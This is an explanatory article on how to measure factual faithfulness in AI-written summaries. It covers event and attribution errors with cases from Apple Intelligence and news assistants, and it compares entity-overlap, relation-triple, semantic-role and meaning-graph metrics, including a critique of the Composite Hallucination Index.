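*Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) applied FRANK's error types to more than 100,000 summaries from ten later models, ranging from BART to GPT-4 Turbo. Out-of-article and entity errors were common, and coreference errors were rare. The language model Llama-3-70B assigned the types, so the result partly reflects that model's biases. Human labels are not fully reliable either, because agreement between annotators (kappa) was below 0.5 in the existing collections with detailed human labels that Oh and colleagues examined.

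In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) designed error types for conversation summaries and had human annotators look for them. Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries, and most types of hallucination each occurred in about 15% to 30% of the summaries.

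Several of these types need no new name at all:

- In a speaker misattribution, the summary confuses the speakers. For example, it has the assistant call a recipe "yummy" when the user did.
- In a wrong turn sequence, the summary changes the order of the conversation, perhaps by putting a user's answer before the assistant's question.
- In wrong linking, the summary connects the wrong items. One summary had the assistant suggest the series "Young Sheldon" on the streaming service Peacock, although it had suggested it on Netflix.

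About 24% of the summaries attributed something to the wrong speaker or put turns in the wrong order. The speakers in these conversations were labeled only "Human" and "Assistant", which are not names, so confusing them would not change source precision.

The 70.3% figure is not a general error rate for current models, since the annotators were strict, the collection is small, and the conversations have an unusual form. The collection is useful here mainly because a capable model made the errors without researchers planting them.

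Errors also remain common in widely used products. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited source. That figure covers unsupported claims of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many used only names found in the source.

### Event errors

An event error misstates what happened. It may present a planned, threatened or denied act as completed, or replace one event with another. Entity scores do not count the verbs, tenses and negations that carry this information.

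Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple devices, condensed several notifications into one line. In December 2024 the BBC complained that one of these summaries of its news alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. Police had arrested him after the murder of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of a health insurance company.

The BBC did not publish the original alert with its complaint, and heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* noted that the alert's wording was unclear, so readers of these reports cannot compare the summary with its exact source. But "Luigi Mangione" is the only name in the false statement. If the alert contained that name, as seems very likely, source precision for the statement is 1/1.

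The same BBC report describes another case in which the source is clearer. On 21 November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts included "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. A ProPublica journalist had drawn attention to a screenshot of the summary, but the BBC could not independently verify the screenshot.

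The false statement again contains only one name, and the name is correct. Leaving out the court lowers source recall, but so would leaving it out of a faithful summary such as "Warrant issued for Netanyahu". The word "arrest" also comes from the original story. The error is reporting permission to arrest somebody as an arrest.

The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more summaries, from January 2025. One of them reported that Littler had won the PDC World Championship, when he had won only the semi-final and the final had not yet taken place. The summary named the right player and tournament.

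The other summary falsely reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. It appeared to come from a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player. An entity check could have caught this error, but only if the story never mentioned Nadal, because even one passing mention would have given his name a match.

Apple turned off the summaries for news apps in January 2025 and later announced their return with iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. 9to5Mac reported that the summaries returned with a warning about possible errors and a label identifying the text as an AI summary. Apple gave few details about what it had changed in the underlying model.

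AI assistants that answer questions about the news make similar mistakes. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, collects examples that journalists found:

- Perplexity wrote that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. One of its sources had mentioned 25 years of rule, which included four years as prime minister.
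- ChatGPT blamed a stock market crash in April 2025 on the escalation of a trade dispute. The journalist who checked the answer attributed the turmoil to a different event, the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April.
- Perplexity described surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it.

In each case the assistant named the right people or country but misstated the office held, the cause or the legal position. The mistake about Putin involves only a small change in wording. "Putin has ruled for 25 years" and "Putin has been president for 25 years" contain the same name and number, but only the first is true.

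### Attribution errors

An attribution error assigns a statement, act or quality to the wrong person or body. It can matter even when the statement itself is accurate. "Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy Eurofin" reports the planned purchase correctly, but a reader would take it as confirmation from the buyer, when only a minister said it in the source.

A summary can also omit the speaker's name, and source precision is still 1. "Norbank will buy Eurofin" presents Silva's statement as a fact, so if she was wrong, the summary is wrong too. Ramnath and colleagues call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8% of their summaries. They treat it as a matter of judgement and don't count it as a hallucination. It may do no harm in casual conversation, but it could matter in a record of what a customer told a bank.

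Some summaries make attribution errors by resolving an ambiguity in the source. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model behind Apple's summaries on about 70,000 short texts. Each text mentioned two people with different professions and then used a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the ambiguity, but 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one person. Of those summaries, 67% followed gender stereotypes.

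The non-profit also wrote 900 ambiguous texts about other social characteristics. Apple's model invented a connection in 15% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemma3-1B, a smaller Google model. In an example from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, one of two clients has tested positive, but the text doesn't identify which. The summary assigned the result to the client described as gay in the text.

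Because AI Forensics wrote the texts to be ambiguous, these percentages do not measure how often the model makes such mistakes in ordinary messages. They do show that an attribution error need not contradict the source. The client in the summary might be the one who tested positive, but the source gives no grounds for choosing between the two. An entity check would miss the error even if the clients were named, because both are in the source.

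News answers can wrongly credit a claim to a publisher. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, significant sourcing problems in 31% and significant accuracy problems in 20%. The 31% includes answers with no sources as well as claims that the cited source did not support, so it is not a misattribution rate.

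A summary can name the right entities and still mislead. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence without mentioning that it was satire. It also altered a quotation, and its link for the segment led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper. Musk and Radio France were both relevant names, but a reader would have thought the broadcaster had made the claim in earnest.

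The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. When the EBU compared only the BBC's results from both rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. The assistants were also using several sources at once to answer questions, and such answers are harder to check than a summary of one document. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists attributing a quotation to the wrong speaker and attributing an opinion to the wrong person as separate faults, and an answer can contain either without introducing an unfamiliar name.

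Meeting summaries have an additional source of attribution errors, because the summariser usually works from a transcript produced by speech recognition software, which has to identify who spoke as well as what they said. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two international competitions, examined how mistakes in these transcripts affect summaries. For each meeting, a language model wrote summaries of about 200 words from the competing systems' transcripts, with instructions to preserve who had said or proposed what. The review notes that a language model can compensate for some transcript errors, including errors about the speaker.

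*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more direct check for these mistakes, in which a language model must quote each phrase in the summary that credits the wrong speaker and name both that speaker and the correct one. This check depends on the link between a person and a statement, which an entity score discards.

Suppose Maria and Tom attend a meeting, and Maria agrees to write a report. If the transcript records this correctly but the summary gives the task to Tom, the summary is unfaithful. If the transcript wrongly attributes Maria's words to Tom and the summary repeats the error, the summary is faithful to the transcript but false about the meeting. Source precision is perfect in both cases, as long as the transcript mentions Tom.

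## How well do entity scores track human judgements of faithfulness?

False relations between real names would matter little if summarisation programs rarely produced them. Comparing entity scores with human judgements of real summaries is one way to check. Fischer, Remus and Biemann (2022) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries* for an entity score and six other metrics, all comparing the summary with its source.

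This entity score is a graded version of source precision. The spaCy library finds the entities in the summary and the source and sorts them by type. The program then compares each summary entity with the source entities of the same type, keeps the highest similarity, and averages these values over all the summary's entities. A score of 1 means every entity in the summary has a perfect match in the source.

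### Correlation with human scores

The human scores came from two collections. The first has 2,000 XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked the unsupported words, so a summary's human score is roughly the share of its words that are faithful. The second is SummEval, whose 1,600 summaries have consistency ratings from 1 to 5. The table gives the Pearson correlations over all the summaries in each collection, and its last column gives the results of a separate test on sentence pairs.

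| Metric | What it compares | XSum | SummEval | Sentence pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Each summary word with the source word closest in meaning | 0.50 | 0.17 | 77.5% |
| Semantic roles | Phrases with the same role, such as who, what or when | 0.39 | 0.13 | 69.4% |
| Sentence similarity | Each summary sentence with the most similar source sentence | 0.39 | 0.24 | 69.7% |
| Entailment | Whether the source entails each summary sentence | 0.37 | 0.22 | 88.5% |
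| Entity overlap | Names of the same type | 0.25 | 0.12 | 29.5% |
| Question answering | Answers that the two texts give to the same questions | 0.23 | 0.13 | 71.9% |
| Relation triples | Subject, relation and object | 0.17 | 0.10 | 49.0% |

The entity score's Pearson correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was 0.25 on XSum and 0.12 on SummEval. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in human judgements that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for. That share is about 6% on XSum and 1.4% on SummEval, so the score is a poor guide to how faithful people will find a particular summary.

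All seven metrics did worse on SummEval. Fischer and colleagues had tuned them on the XSum collection, and SummEval's consistency scores also vary little. According to *CHI*, 81.6% of SummEval summaries have the highest possible score.

The XSum figures probably overstate how well the entity score tracks human judgements. The human score counts faithful words, so one false verb lowers it only a little. If a source has "I love you" and the summary has "I hate you", two of the three words are faithful and the summary scores 66%. A summary with the right names and the wrong verb therefore gets a fairly high human score, which agrees quite well with its perfect entity score.

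The same scoring puts the entailment metric at a disadvantage. One summary claimed that Moscow had imposed sanctions on Turkey, when the source said Russia had suspended them. The entailment metric gave it 0%, which is correct if a faithful summary must have no false statements. But Fischer and colleagues counted such cases as errors by the metric, because most of the words were faithful.

### The test with 373 sentence pairs

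The test on sentence pairs avoids this problem, since a metric only has to give the faithful sentence in each pair a higher score than the unfaithful one. It uses 373 source sentences from CNN/DailyMail, each with one faithful and one unfaithful summary sentence from the same program.

The entity score was right for only 110 of the pairs (29.5%), which Fischer and colleagues described as worse than random, since guessing would be right half the time. Entailment was right for 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 83.9% for human crowd workers.

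That description is misleading because a tie counted as a wrong answer, and a random guess never produces a tie. In *Finding Factual Inconsistencies in Abstractive Summaries*, the master's thesis on which the paper builds, Fischer (2021) looked through examples to explain the low figure. In almost all of them, every name in both summary sentences also appeared in the source, so both sentences got the same score. The 29.5% therefore mainly reflects ties and is not evidence that unfaithful sentences tended to score higher.

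Neither publication reports the number of ties, but we can work out the range of possible results if a coin toss had settled them. The entity score would have been right for 29.5% of the pairs if none of the remaining 263 were ties, and about 65% if all of them were. Fischer's examples suggest a figure nearer the top of this range, which would be better than chance but well below the result for entailment.

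Other results from the thesis show how strongly ties affect such percentages. The 29.5% came from the best of eight versions of the entity score, which compared names by the similarity of their embeddings. The version that required an exact match was right for 18.5%. The effect was even larger for sentence similarity. A metric that counted only summary sentences identical to a source sentence was right for 3% of the pairs, because almost every sentence scored zero. A graded measure of similarity was right for 69.7%.

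The 88.5% for entailment was the best of several results and came from a version of the language model RoBERTa. A version of BART trained on the same entailment data reached 77.2%, still far above the entity score.

### Why the entity score was wrong

Fischer and colleagues also examined 100 XSum summaries on which the entity score disagreed with the human score. The entity score was too high in 50 of them and too low in the other 50. Some summaries had more than one problem, so the percentages for each group add up to more than 100.

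| Problem | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| The program found no entities in the summary, so the score defaulted to 100% | 50% | – |
| The program missed an important entity, such as leukaemia | 26% | 61% |
| The source had no entity of the same type, so the calculation skipped the summary's entity | 16% | – |
| The entities matched correctly, but the summary's faithfulness depended on something else | 14% | 30% |
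| The two texts used different forms of a name, such as "Myles Anderson" and "Anderson" | – | 24% |
| The program gave an entity the wrong type, such as labelling "World" as a person | – | 12% |
| The program split an entity wrongly, such as "1.5million" | – | 12% |

Half of the scores that were too high came from Fischer and colleagues' decision to give summaries without names a score of 100%. A summary without names can still be false, even though it can't contain an invented name. Leaving such summaries unscored would be safer.

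The rule that skips entities without a counterpart is worse, because it leaves out errors the score should catch. If an article mentions no country and the summary adds one, the invented country doesn't affect the score.

Many of the entities were missed because the summaries in this collection are in lower case, and programs that find names rely heavily on capital letters. Fischer and colleagues suggest restoring the capitals first. The format of the data may therefore explain some of the weak correlation on XSum, and an entity score might do better on normally capitalised text.

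### How much a passed check tells a reader

Source precision does not measure how many summaries are faithful. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, Nan and colleagues measured source precision at 99.4%, but Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 27% of the summaries in a different sample.

How much a passed entity check tells us also depends on how many errors involve an invented name. In *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Shen, Liang and Xuan (2023) found 36 errors in 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries by BART-base, a smaller version of BART. Seventeen misused a name or a reference to a person from the source, eight involved an invented name, and the other 11 concerned events, times, numbers and spelling. In one misuse, the summary attributed a count of 310,000 deaths in Syria to the United Nations. The count came from the Syrian Observatory for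 Human Rights, and the UN's own estimate, also in the article, was at least 220,000.

Eight of 36 is about a fifth. Suppose, then, that 270 of 1,000 summaries contain an error and that a fifth of those 270 contain an invented name. An entity check that finds every invented name and never raises a false alarm would give these results:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check finds an invented name | 54 | 0 | 54 |
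| Summary passes | 216 | 730 | 946 |

The check finds 54 of the 270 unfaithful summaries and passes the other 216. Those 216 make up 23% of the 946 summaries that pass, so a pass lowers the estimated chance that a summary is unfaithful only from 27% to 23%.

The check still labels 784 of the 1,000 summaries correctly, but a program that labelled every summary faithful would be correct on 730.

More generally, let p be the share of summaries with an error and s the share of those that contain an invented name. For a perfect entity check:

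Chance of an error after passing = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 0.27, this chance falls to 5% only when s reaches about 0.86, meaning that about six in seven unfaithful summaries contain an invented name.

An entity score can also miss a real improvement. Shen and colleagues changed BART-base's training to help it link names to the right sentences and pronouns. In the 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries, misused names and references fell from 17 to 7, while invented names fell only from 8 to 7. Source precision would hardly have changed. The researchers counted the errors themselves in a small sample, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

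### Names that are true but not in the source

The calculation so far leaves out false alarms, which real checks do raise, for instance when a summary writes "UK" for "United Kingdom". If a check wrongly flagged 10% of the 730 faithful summaries, it would flag 127 summaries in total, and only 54 of them, or 43%, would be unfaithful.

A name can be true but absent from the source, and whether flagging it is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the check. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 entities, including dates and numbers, from 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. They first checked whether the article supported each entity in its context. If it didn't, they searched for the information online.

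| Label | Share of entities |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| In the article, but misused | 1.9% |

About 30% of the entities in the summaries added something that was not in the article, and just over half of these additions were true. For example, one article referred to Jean-Claude Juncker only as "Mr Juncker", and BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. A strict faithfulness check on entities would be right to flag them, but a reader who only wants true statements would consider these flags false alarms. Nan and colleagues' lenient rule would flag neither, because the words "Juncker" and "European" both occur in the article.

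Cao and colleagues found that checking whether an entity occurs in the article was 92.9% accurate at identifying additions, but only 81.3% accurate at identifying false entities. They had first removed the entities that BART took from the article and misused, which this check would pass. Including them would probably have lowered the 92.9% figure by only about two points, because they were rare. The labels cover only entities, so a false verb between two correct names would not count as an error.

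The two counts of BART's errors on XSum conflict. Cao and colleagues found 421 false or unconfirmed additions and 55 misused entities. Shen and colleagues found one invented name and 23 misused names or references in 100 summaries by BART-base. They counted wrong places, numbers and times separately, which may explain some of the difference. The share of errors that involve invented names depends on how researchers define these errors, so the figure of one fifth may not hold for other collections.

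### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Cao and colleagues also developed a method for separating true additions from false ones. It hides an entity in the summary and uses two language models to calculate how likely that entity is to fill the gap. One model receives only the rest of the summary, c, while the other also receives the source document, x.

Prior probability = P(e | c)

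Posterior probability = P(e | c, x)

Here e is the hidden entity. If it has several tokens, the method multiplies their probabilities, each calculated with the earlier tokens visible. The researchers trained the second model by hiding one entity in each human-written summary and having the model restore it using the article.

If the source states a name, reading the source should make that name much more likely. A false name should have a low probability both before the model reads the source (the prior) and after (the posterior), because the source should provide little evidence for it. In one false summary, BART named a café "Waverley". Many names could fit there, and an article that doesn't point to "Waverley" would not make it much more likely. A true addition, such as "Jean-Claude" before "Juncker", can have a high posterior even though the article omits it, because the model learned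 the connection in training.

A classifier then compares each entity with the 20 labelled entities most similar to it in the two probabilities and in whether they occur in the article. This raised accuracy at identifying false entities from 81.3% to 90.9%. At identifying additions, which are entities the article doesn't support, the classifier was hardly better than the simple name check (93.1% compared with 92.9%). The probabilities were therefore useful mainly for judging whether an addition was true.

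When the classifier had to label each entity as supported, true but added, or false, it found only 56% of the false ones. On the XSum part of FRANK, its correlation with human judgements of whole summaries was 0.18, which was higher than the other metrics compared but still low.

The method also depends on its models' training data. Many of the true additions had a high posterior probability when Cao and colleagues trained the second model on XSum, but a very low one when they trained it on CNN/DailyMail. A model might therefore reject a true name because its training data did not cover the subject. *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* by Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) describes a more transparent approach, which links names to an external knowledge base. The knowledge base provided a source for many of the true additions.

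### Tests on newer models

The summaries in these experiments came from models that are now several years old. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) tested entity F1 on the output of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Their program converted each text into a graph of its meaning and compared the named entities in the graphs. People judged 100 examples for each task.

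The correlation between entity F1 and the human scores ranged from −0.13 to −0.06 when the model answered general-knowledge questions, and was 0.07 for questions about conversations. With 100 examples, the margin of error is about ±0.2, so none of these correlations differs clearly from zero.

For summaries of chat conversations, Malin and colleagues listed only the metrics that correlated positively with human judgements, and entity F1 was not among them. The correlation was 0.22 for BERTScore and 0.58 for a language-model judge. The researchers suggest that most metrics did badly because summaries can contain similar entities but differ in meaning. Source precision might have done somewhat better than F1, which also penalises summaries with few names.

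Other automatic scores also track human judgements poorly for newer models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested entailment scores on clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best correlation with human faithfulness scores was 0.30, but it came from only 51 summaries, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.53. The entailment scores were worst at tracking human ratings for unsupported claims.

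Entity scores will probably track human judgements less well as models invent fewer names. If nearly every summary has a source precision of 1, the score barely varies and can't rank them by faithfulness. Most of the remaining errors would be ones the score can't detect.

### What entity scores are still useful for

An entity check is fast and flags specific words. If it flags "Delhi" in a summary of an article that never mentions Delhi, an editor can confirm the problem with a text search. It is a reasonable first filter, but a pass does not prove that the summary is faithful.

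Researchers also use entity checks to study how models make mistakes. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) examines models that summarise a text in languages other than its own. It counts an entity as hallucinated if it occurs in neither the source nor the reference summary, then measures the probability each layer assigns to that entity's tokens. Including the reference avoids some false alarms, but it also misses unsupported names that the human writer used too.

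Entity scores can also be used to clean training data, as Nan and colleagues did. In his thesis, Fischer kept only the XSum training examples whose references had no names missing from the article, which reduced the set from 204,045 examples to 101,844. Two models trained on the smaller set wrote summaries that were slightly closer to their sources according to BERTScore, which rose from 91.7 to 92.5 for one model and from 89.7 to 90.3 for the other. Their ROUGE-1 scores fell by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

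Filtering the examples by BERTScore instead kept 146,745 of them, brought almost the same gains, and lowered ROUGE-1 by only about one point. The entity filter therefore seems to discard many useful examples, although no one rated the resulting summaries by hand.

Entity checks can also guide training. Xiao and Carenini trained models to copy whole names from the source, which improved source precision, and the models chose content almost as well as before. Cao and colleagues used their classifier to penalise false entities during training. With the stronger of two penalties, the share of entities missing from the source fell from 42.0% to 32.8%, and two separate faithfulness metrics improved, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 43.0.

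An entity score can improve a combined metric, but only slightly. Fischer and colleagues fitted weighted sums of their metrics to the human scores on XSum and tested them on held-out summaries. BERTScore alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.485. Adding the entity score raised it to 0.493, while adding question answering instead raised it to 0.514 and adding entailment raised it to 0.535. BERTScore, entailment and question answering together reached 0.559 without the entity score.

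## Can a metric compare relations instead of entities?

An entity score misses false relations because it discards the links between names. A relation metric extracts the summary's statements about who did what to whom and checks them against another text, usually the source document.

Suppose a source says "Norbank may buy Eurofin in June", and a summary reverses the deal and says "Eurofin may buy Norbank in June". Both names are in the source, so source precision is 1. Researchers have tried four ways of representing such sentences so that a program can tell them apart.

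### Subject-relation-object triples

As a triple, the source sentence becomes (Norbank, may buy, Eurofin). The reversed summary becomes (Eurofin, may buy, Norbank), which doesn't match. Neither triple has a slot for the date.

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, used triples to compare a machine summary with a reference summary. Their program keeps only the machine summary's triples whose subject and relation also occur together in the reference. It then calculates how many of these have the right object:

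Factual accuracy = |F_T′ ∩ F_G′| / |F_G′|

F_G′ is the set of triples kept from the machine summary, and F_T′ is the set of corresponding triples from the reference. If the reference gives Brad Pitt's year of birth as 1963 and the summary gives 1961, factual accuracy is 0, but ROUGE-1 is 0.83.

The filter avoids penalising claims that the reference doesn't cover, but it can also hide a role swap. If the reference has Norbank as the buyer, it contains no triple that begins (Eurofin, may buy), so the program drops the false triple and has nothing left to score.

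Later work, such as the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), often presents triple overlap as a comparison with the source document. That version would not need a reference summary, but Goodrich and colleagues tested the version that does.

### Dependency arcs

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. The main links, or arcs, in the Norbank sentence are:

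- buy → Norbank (subject)
- buy → Eurofin (object)
- buy → may (auxiliary verb)
- buy → June (time)

In the reversed summary, the subject and object arcs are false and the other two are true.

In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), Goyal and Durrett trained a neural network to predict whether the source entails the relation expressed by each arc in a summary. They average the arc scores, so a perfect model that counted all four arcs would give the reversed summary 0.5. Strictly, one false arc should make the whole sentence false, but using the lowest arc score instead of the average gave unstable results. A later version, in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), rejects a summary if any arc is false.

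Goyal and Durrett's method preferred the faithful sentence in 83.6% of 373 sentence pairs, the same pairs on which Fischer and colleagues later tested their entity score. Simply counting the arcs that the summary shared with the source, with ties broken at random, was right for 74.8%. The entity score could have reached only about 65%, even with the most favourable treatment of ties.

An ordinary entailment model built on the same network judged 82.0% of the pairs correctly, only about six pairs fewer than the arc method. The main advantage of arcs is therefore that they show where the error is. Arcs don't mark negation, so the network has to detect a "not" from the surrounding words.

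### Semantic roles

Semantic role labelling identifies the part each phrase plays in an event. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) introduced SRLScore, a reference-free metric with seven slots for each verb: agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time and location. For the Norbank sentence, the agent is Norbank, the relation is "buy", the patient is Eurofin and the time is "in June". The agent and patient stay the same if the sentence becomes "Eurofin may be bought by Norbank".

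SRLScore compares each set of slots from the summary, f, with every set from the source, g. It keeps the best match for each f and averages the results. The score for one comparison is:

S(f | g) = Σ wᵢ · sim(fᵢ, gᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of slot i, sim is the similarity of its contents in the two texts, and both sums cover only the slots filled in the summary. With equal weights and exact matching, the reversed summary scores 0.5, because only two of its four slots match, the relation and the time. But "Norbank will buy Eurofin in June" scores 1, because no slot holds the word "may".

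The extra slots helped a little. On SummEval, the best correlation with human consistency scores was 0.43 with seven slots and 0.41 with only agent, relation and patient. On a small set of XSum summaries, it was 0.20 with seven slots and 0.13 with three. Triples were also the weakest of the seven metrics that Fischer and colleagues correlated with human scores.

### Meaning graphs

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) turns a sentence into a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are the relations between them. In the graph of the Norbank sentence, a node for "possible" points to "buy", which points to Norbank as the buyer, Eurofin as the thing bought and June as the time. "Norbank will buy Eurofin in June" has no "possible" node, so the graphs differ. But AMR leaves out tense, so "will buy" and "bought" get the same graph.

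In a real example from *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an article cited a report that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but a summary stated that Trump had said he would fire him. The summary's graph lacks the "consider" node.

FactGraph combines the text and graphs of the source and summary. On its development data, the full model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 91.2%, compared with 88.4% for the text alone and 77.7% for the graphs alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the graphs, which covered only the five source sentences most similar to the summary. But simple graph overlap was also weak. Its correlation with human judgements was at most 0.13, the same as ROUGE-L's, while FactGraph, which learned from thousands of human labels, reached 0.35.

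*AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses graphs only to create training examples. It converts a sentence from a reference summary into a graph, introduces an error and turns the graph back into text. The error may swap the agent and patient, add a negation or reverse cause and effect. *AMRFact* then trains RoBERTa, a language model, to distinguish the original sentences from the altered ones. The resulting metric takes the source and summary as input in ordinary text.

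| Metric | What it checks | Against what | Needs a reference to score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodrich and colleagues | Triples | Triples from the reference | Yes |
| Goyal and Durrett | Dependency arcs | Source text | No |
| SRLScore | Semantic roles | Roles from the source | No |
| FactGraph | Text and meaning graph | Source text and graphs | No |
| AMRFact | Text | Source text | No, only for training |

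### Why exact matching fails

The same fact can produce different triples. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of "Person was born in that town" and "That town is the birthplace of Person", which have different subjects, relations and objects. When they extracted triples in the text's own wording, the correlation with human ratings on a random set of summaries was only 0.128. Their best model, which chose relations from a fixed list, reached 0.453, and ROUGE-2 reached 0.435. With only 30 summaries, that difference means little.

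A fixed list of relations makes triples easier to compare but can't represent every relation. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) gives the example of a report stating that a company's net cash "was largely driven by investing activities". The metric flags "driven by" as a hallucination because it isn't on the list, even though the report uses those words.

Matching by similarity allows some paraphrase but causes its own errors. SRLScore gave only 0.10 to a faithful summary that used "resign" where the source had "step down". The human raters gave 0 to another summary, which changed the cricketer Chris Tremlett's first name to James, but SRLScore gave it 0.87 because nearly everything else matched.

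A fact may also be spread over several sentences. If a source says that Erik Dahl runs Norbank and later that "he has resigned", no single sentence contains the triple (Norbank's chief, resign, –). A program can first link "he" to Dahl, but this step doesn't always help. It raised SRLScore's correlation on the XSum summaries from 0.20 to 0.27 but lowered it on a CNN/DailyMail set from 0.67 to 0.65. It also increased the time per summary from about 2 seconds to 19.

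Some statements, true or false, have no counterpart in the source. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) tested a relation metric on sports reports written from game data. The metric missed a false claim about points scored in one half, along with other errors in facts that took a different form from those in the data.

Omissions are difficult because some are harmless and others change the meaning. A summary may drop "in June" and remain faithful. But "Norbank will buy Eurofin" is misleading if the source reads "Norbank will buy Eurofin only if regulators agree". SRLScore ignores slots that are empty in the summary, and Goyal and Durrett check only the summary's arcs, so neither method penalises the missing condition. Requiring every detail to match would catch the missing condition but would also penalise the missing date.

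Extraction adds further errors. On its own test data, the extractor behind Goodrich and colleagues' best result had a precision of 72% and a recall of 61%, although some of the apparent errors came from faulty labels. Newer models still make mistakes. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) reports a manual check of relations that a system using GPT-5 had extracted from articles. When a fact check failed, the source usually contained the relevant relation, but the system had stated it inaccurately. A metric could wrongly count such a mistake as an error in the summary.

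Finally, a triple can't hold a link between two statements. "Norbank cut jobs because profits fell" and "Profits fell because Norbank cut jobs" both contain (Norbank, cut, jobs) and (profits, fall, –). A metric that depends only on the set of triples gives them the same score, just as an entity metric gives the same score to summaries with the same names. In a real case from *AMRFact*, an article reported that a British peer had signed a letter a week before a ruling that he was unfit to face charges, but the summary put the ruling first.

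Qiu and colleagues' metric detected that error. When they removed the examples of false order and causation from its training data, its average balanced accuracy fell from 68.2% to 63.4%, a larger drop than removing any other error type caused. Those examples made up only 3.7% of the data, so a metric may need very few of them to learn about order and causation.

### The Composite Hallucination Index

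The Composite Hallucination Index (CHI), published in September 2026, combines separate indices for entities, relations and quantities. All three use the reference summary, so CHI is not reference-free.

In *CHI*, I, R and G are the sets of entities in the source (input), the reference and the generated summary. The entity index has five terms:

- Extractiveness: EF = 3|I∩R∩G| / (|I| + |R| + |G|)
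- Positive hallucination: PH = 2|R∩G| / (|R| + |G|)
- Over focus: OF = 2|I∩G| / (|I| + |G|)
- Negative hallucination: NH = the share of G that is in neither I nor R
- Lost focus: LF = (|R| − |I∩R| + |I∩R∩G|) / (|R| + |G|)

It treats the first two as desirable:

EHI = (e^EF + e^PH) / (e^EF + e^PH + e^OF + e^NH + e^LF)

The over-focus term is the same as source F1, but here a higher value lowers the score. The table shows the effect for a source with 20 entities and a summary and reference with four each. All of the reference's entities are in the source except in the second row, where none are, which can happen with XSum references.

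| The summary's four names | Found in the source | Found in the reference | EHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, same as the reference | 4 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Unsupported, same as the reference | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Supported, different from the reference | 4 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

A summary with four unsupported names can score higher than one with four supported names if the reference summary contains the unsupported ones. The index is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness, even for names.

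The relation index uses similar terms for subject-verb-object triples and adds a sixth, meant to capture relations assembled wrongly from partly supported pieces. Two triples match if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85. This lets paraphrases match, but a triple with its subject and object swapped might also match, since it contains the same words.

CHI is the harmonic mean of the three indices:

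CHI = 3 / (1/EHI + 1/RHI + 1/QHI)

RHI is the relation index and QHI is the quantity index. The published formulas can't give scores above about 0.64 for entities or quantities, or 0.58 for relations, because no term can be negative and the two desirable terms can't exceed 1. But the paper's case studies include scores of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.89 for these indices. Those scores must come from some other calculation, so it's unclear exactly what the SummEval results below measure.

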